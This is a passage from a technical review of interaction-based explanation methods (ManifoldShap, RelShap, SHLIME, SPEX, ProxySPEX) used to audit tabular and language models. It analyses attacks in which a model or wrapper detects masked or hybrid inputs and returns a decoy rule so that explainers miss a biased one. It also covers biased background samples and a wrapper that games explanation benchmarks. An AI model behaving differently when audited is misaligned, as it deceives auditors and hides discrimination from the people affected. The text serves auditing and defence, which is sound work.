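| ManifoldShap, exact region | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Joint baseline, averaged over rows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Valid knockoffs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, knowing one feature reveals the other, so the second adds nothing. The pair scores −1, as it did under the "either" rule at the start, where one feature really could substitute for the other. Here, they substitute for each other only as sources of information. The score may be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the data reveal about the output, but it would mislead one who wants to know how the model combines its inputs. The Shapley values don't show this difference, because they are the same with marginal and conditional replacement.

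Weaker dependence has a smaller effect. If the two features agree with probability $c$, the conditional pair score for this applicant is $1-2c$, which is the correlation with its sign reversed. An applicant with two zeros gets the opposite score, and one with unequal features gets zero. The scores therefore average to zero over the whole population, but individual explanations still contain false interactions.

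Realistic replacement conflicts with the earlier test for pairs that should not interact. A genuine points system scores zero on that test with marginal replacement, but it can fail with conditional replacement or ManifoldShap. The auditor should run the test with marginal replacement and use a realistic method separately to check whether the sensitive feature regains its importance.

Conditional replacement also lets a company lower a feature's Shapley value by adding copies of that feature. If a model uses only sex, and the company adds nine exact copies of sex that the model ignores, the Shapley value for sex falls, by calculation, to a tenth of the original. With marginal replacement, the value stays the same.

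As mentioned earlier, shapiq already offers conditional replacement, but no published experiment appears to have tested conditional pair scores against a scaffold.

### Enforcing exact rules

Some hybrids are impossible, not just unusual. In a bank's database, for instance, a customer's age may determine their life stage, so a 35-year-old cannot be "older". *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) extracts such rules from the database's structure, the query that produced the dataset, and the data itself, then makes every hybrid obey them. If the coalition contains an age of 35, life stage becomes "middle", whichever background row supplies the other values.

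To test it, Lee and colleagues used a model that depended only on whether age exceeded 50, except on inputs that broke the rule. On those, it added an amount that depended on life stage. The table shows how often each method's coalitions broke the rule:

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

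RelShap always ranked age above life stage, however large the added amount. The other methods sometimes ranked life stage first, and Kernel SHAP did so more often as the amount grew. On German Credit, 19 per cent of Kernel SHAP's coalitions broke at least one exact dependency, and on a customer-churn dataset 96 per cent did.

This attack was easier to stop than a trained scaffold because it changed the model only on inputs that RelShap excludes by design. RelShap would not exclude a retired 24-year-old, who breaks no database rule, so a scaffold could still recognise such an input as artificial. RelShap also depends on correct rules. Lee and colleagues warn that small datasets can suggest false rules, and a company that supplies the database could invent them.

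RelShap has only been tested on single-feature scores, but its value function would also work for pairs. The scores would then need careful reading. If feature $a$ determines feature $b$, adding $b$ to a coalition that contains $a$ changes nothing, so

$$\Delta_{ab}(S)=-\big[v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)\big]$$

By this calculation, whatever life stage contributes in the absence of age reappears with the opposite sign as an interaction between the two.

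### Combining two explainers

*SHLIME* leaves the hybrids unrealistic and multiplies each feature's SHAP score by its LIME score, since the two explainers fail at different levels of detector accuracy. On COMPAS, the combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually.

These results are weak evidence of a defence, because the experiment used detectors trained against SHAP or LIME, and the paper concedes that a fair comparison would need one trained against the combination. Multiplying the scores also breaks the Shapley efficiency property and turns two negative scores into a positive one. SHLIME has no interaction version. Building one would require pair scores from both explainers, but the usual linear form of LIME produces none.

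### The background sample still matters

Realistic replacement does little against biased background sampling, because every row the company selects is genuine and can pass a filter. ManifoldShap would complicate the company's calculations. It divides by the number of accepted hybrids, which differs between coalitions, so a sample's score is no longer the average of its rows' scores. But the company could still try different samples and keep the one with the smallest score.

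Laberge and colleagues leave an attack on conditional Shapley values to future work. An obvious target would be the data from which the auditor has to learn the conditional distribution, the region $Z$ or the knockoff sampler. If the company selects those data too, it can influence the replacement values without changing the model.

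## Interaction explanations of language models

An explainer for a language model treats the words, sentences or documents in a prompt as features. It usually removes a feature by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder, so it needs no background rows. The masked prompts correspond to hybrid inputs, but a scaffold can recognise them far more easily. Long prompts have so many possible masks that some explainers may never submit the intact prompt.

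### From a prompt to a value function

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Replacing "never" with a placeholder changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Single-word scores are positive for "never" and "fails" separately, while an interaction score can show that the two words are positive only as a pair.

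The value function has to turn the model's response into a number. For a sentiment classifier, Kang and colleagues use its raw score for the positive class. For a model that writes text, they record its answer to the intact prompt, then measure the probability the model assigns to that answer when given the masked prompt. For a true-or-false question to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, they subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". An auditor who uses these methods needs the model's probabilities as well as its text.

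### SPEX

A 1,000-word prompt contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, far too many to score one by one. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few groups matter and that most of these are small. It writes the value function as

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

where $F(T)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the group $T$. For a pair, it equals a quarter of the average discrete derivative, with equal weight on every coalition of the other parts. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, a short list of the large ones is enough to predict $v$. Kang and colleagues give formulas that convert such a list into SII, Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap scores.

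SPEX chooses all its masks before it queries the model. It first draws three random sets of 256 masks. Each set groups the coefficients into 256 sums, and because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats each set, switching certain parts from kept to hidden or vice versa. A repeat reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if it switches an odd number of parts in $T$. The pattern of reversals identifies $T$, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message despite noise. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found from the sums and searches them again.

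At this setting, SPEX needs 21,504 model calls for prompts with 12 to 36 parts, 31,488 for 93 to 215 parts, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 parts. Kang and colleagues measured how well its surrogate predicted the model's outputs on 10,000 random masks per prompt, using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output.

| Task | Length | SPEX | Best single-part method |
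|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film-review sentiment | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film-review sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions across articles (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The longest reviews needed only 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words in them. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

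SHAP scored −17.3 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the intact prompt, not predict the outputs on random masks. The requirement that values add up to that output matters for detecting a scaffold, and SPEX does not impose it.

### ProxySPEX and its successors

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of calls about tenfold at equal accuracy on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They noticed that when an interaction is large, interactions among its subsets are usually large too. For instance, if three words matter together, some pairs of them probably also matter. Boosted decision trees learn such hierarchies well from few examples.

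ProxySPEX keeps each part of the prompt with probability ½, queries the model on the masked prompts, and fits the trees to the outputs. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tests. For a prompt with $n$ parts, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ model calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts. The trees did poorly on a simulated function with ten five-part interactions and no smaller ones.

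The direct successor, ProxySHAP, comes from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also fits trees, but computes interaction scores from them without the Fourier step. It can then use the same model calls to estimate effects the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ. Correcting for missed effects can make the scores noisier, so the paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

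Other work supports the assumption that few interactions matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) both find that a small share of interactions dominates language models' outputs. Both papers studied ordinary models, however, and a scaffold may not have the same structure.

### When the intact prompt never appears

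Suppose an ideal scaffold applies its biased rule to intact prompts and its decoy rule to masked ones. If an explainer keeps each of $n$ parts with probability ½, a mask leaves the prompt intact with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that 10,000 such masks include the intact prompt is then (a calculation):

| Parts | Possible masks | Chance of including the intact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% |
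| 20 | about 1 million | 0.95% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.0009% |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | effectively zero |

For a long prompt, the explainer would measure only the decoy rule, because masks would almost never leave the prompt intact or nearly intact. In a prompt with 100 parts, 99.8 per cent of masks keep between 35 and 65, and fewer than one in a billion keep 80 or more.

SPEX designs its masks, but this hardly helps against attacks that fool SHAP. By calculation, 255 of the 256 masks in each set are each as random as a series of coin tosses when taken alone, although they are related to one another.

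Even if the explainer did query the intact prompt, assuming that few interactions matter would remove the evidence. The difference $d$ between the two rules' outputs on that prompt adds $d/2^n$, with a positive or negative sign, to every Fourier coefficient. With $n = 20$ parts, each coefficient changes by less than a millionth of $d$, so a method that keeps only the largest coefficients discards the change. Exact Shapley values and pair scores would still contain the uniform offset, but scores computed from only the largest coefficients would describe only the decoy rule.

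With a different sampler, ProxySHAP's correction could restore the offset. The analysis of the correction assumes that every coalition size is equally likely, in which case the intact prompt would be one draw in $n+1$ on average. That works out to about 1 per cent of draws for a prompt of 100 parts, but 100 is well beyond the 30 features for which the paper mainly recommends the correction.

### Held-out masks and the intact prompt

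SPEX and ProxySPEX check their surrogates on masks held out from fitting. These masks also hide about half the prompt, so a scaffold applies the decoy rule to them too. With 20 parts and a decoy rule that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, a surrogate that reproduced the decoy perfectly would have a calculated $R^2$ of 0.999996 over all possible masks, even if it were wrong about the intact prompt. A scaffold could also improve the reported fit, because a simple decoy rule is easier to predict than a real language model.

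The surrogate test described earlier would expose an ideal scaffold with one more query, on the intact prompt, if the surrogate fitted perfectly and the two rules disagreed on that prompt. Real surrogates are less accurate. On the longest reviews, the $R^2$ is 0.71, so the typical error on random masks is 0.54 standard deviations of the output. A difference of that size on the intact prompt would not be suspicious.

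A surrogate for an honest model can also have much larger errors on the intact prompt than on random masks. Suppose an answer depends on $k$ sentences that must all be present. A random mask keeps all of them with probability $2^{-k}$, so out of 10,000 masks, about 1,250 keep them all when $k = 3$, about 10 when $k = 10$, and probably none when $k = 20$. A surrogate could miss the twenty-sentence effect and still fit the held-out masks almost perfectly. Here too, the auditor needs a threshold based on results from honest models on prompts of similar length.

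### Earlier evidence from text classifiers

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that a text classifier can be made to treat masked inputs differently from unmasked ones. They targeted two scores for grading explanations. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the words an explanation highlights are removed. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text.

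Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around a classifier built on the language model BERT. A second BERT model detected whether an input was an original text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. The wrapper passed on the classifier's output for original texts and otherwise returned whichever confidence would improve the grade. The highlighted words made up 10 per cent of each text. These are the comprehensiveness scores for film reviews:

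| Source of the highlighted words | Without wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score on the original reviews stayed at 92.4 per cent. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than LIME's explanations did without it. The detector was 85 to 94 per cent accurate on the reviews and up to 99.8 per cent accurate on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. It also had to identify which label the highlighted words supported. A scaffold has an easier task because it only has to separate intact prompts from masked ones, and a visible placeholder shows which prompts are masked.

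This experiment manipulated the grades but left the explanations of the original texts essentially unchanged. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier attacks that changed text explanations, but those targeted methods based on attention weights or gradients.

The same trick could mislead the removal tests in the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers. These tests hide the parts of the prompt that the surrogate ranks as most influential and measure how much the output changes from its value on the intact prompt. With an ideal scaffold, hiding any part triggers the decoy rule, so even a useless ranking can appear to identify influential parts. An auditor can check for this by hiding the same number of randomly chosen parts and comparing the changes in output.

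As with tabular models, a search in October 2026 found no experiment in which a language model misled an interaction explainer.

### Odd behaviour on broken text

A model can behave differently on masked prompts even without a scaffold, because its developers trained it mostly on natural text. A chat model that receives a prompt full of placeholders, for example, might reasonably respond by asking what is missing. An explanation based on such prompts can therefore mislead even if nobody intended it to.

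Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues argue that deleting words produces unnatural text, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad", and that a classifier's predictions on such text are unreliable. Even if the first paper is right about meaning, a scaffold could still recognise the mask token.

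Mihaila and colleagues have another language model fill the gaps with fluent text and leave the remaining words unchanged. This removes the most obvious sign of an artificial input. But their method has not been tested against a scaffold, and it produces only single-word scores. They judged it by how well these scores matched the words that people had marked as important, a test that a scaffold with a sensible decoy rule could pass. They also instruct the filler model to keep the predicted label in half the samples and change it in the other half, so pair scores based on this text could show interactions that the filler model introduced.

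An auditor can hide one part of the input, then a few, then many, and look for a sudden change in the output. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* argues that interactions are sparse if, among other conditions, a model's average response does not fall too sharply as fewer parts are visible. An ideal scaffold can break this condition because its output may jump as soon as one part is hidden. The output of a model without a scaffold can also change abruptly when an essential word is hidden, so the auditor should compare many single-part deletions.

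Edits that leave the prompt fluent are a better check, because a scaffold should still apply its biased rule to the edited prompts. Kang and colleagues made such an edit while studying a reasoning error, not a scaffold. They gave a small Llama model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Deleting that sentence left a natural prompt and raised the accuracy to 20.8 per cent. A discrimination audit could similarly change an applicant's name or pronouns throughout a CV and compare the model's answers.

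An auditor cannot establish intent from outputs alone. If the surrogate fails on the intact prompt but the model responds consistently to fluent edits, broken text is a plausible cause of the failure. If the fluent edits also reveal a bias that the interaction scores missed, the auditor has evidence that the explanation is wrong, whether or not somebody designed the model to mislead the explainer.

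### No background sample to bias

When an explainer deletes parts of the input or replaces them with a fixed placeholder, the company has no background rows to choose from, so biased background sampling has no direct counterpart. If a language model fills the gaps, its replacements play a similar role to background rows, so the auditor should choose that model and its instructions.

How the prompt is divided into parts also affects the scores. Suppose a model rejects an applicant if the word "she" appears anywhere in a CV, and it appears five times. If each mention is a separate part, each has a Shapley value of one-fifth of the total effect. If masks keep each part with probability ½, adding one mention has an average effect of only one-sixteenth of the total, because it changes the decision only when the other four are hidden. If the auditor groups the five mentions into one part, that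 part receives the whole effect under both methods.
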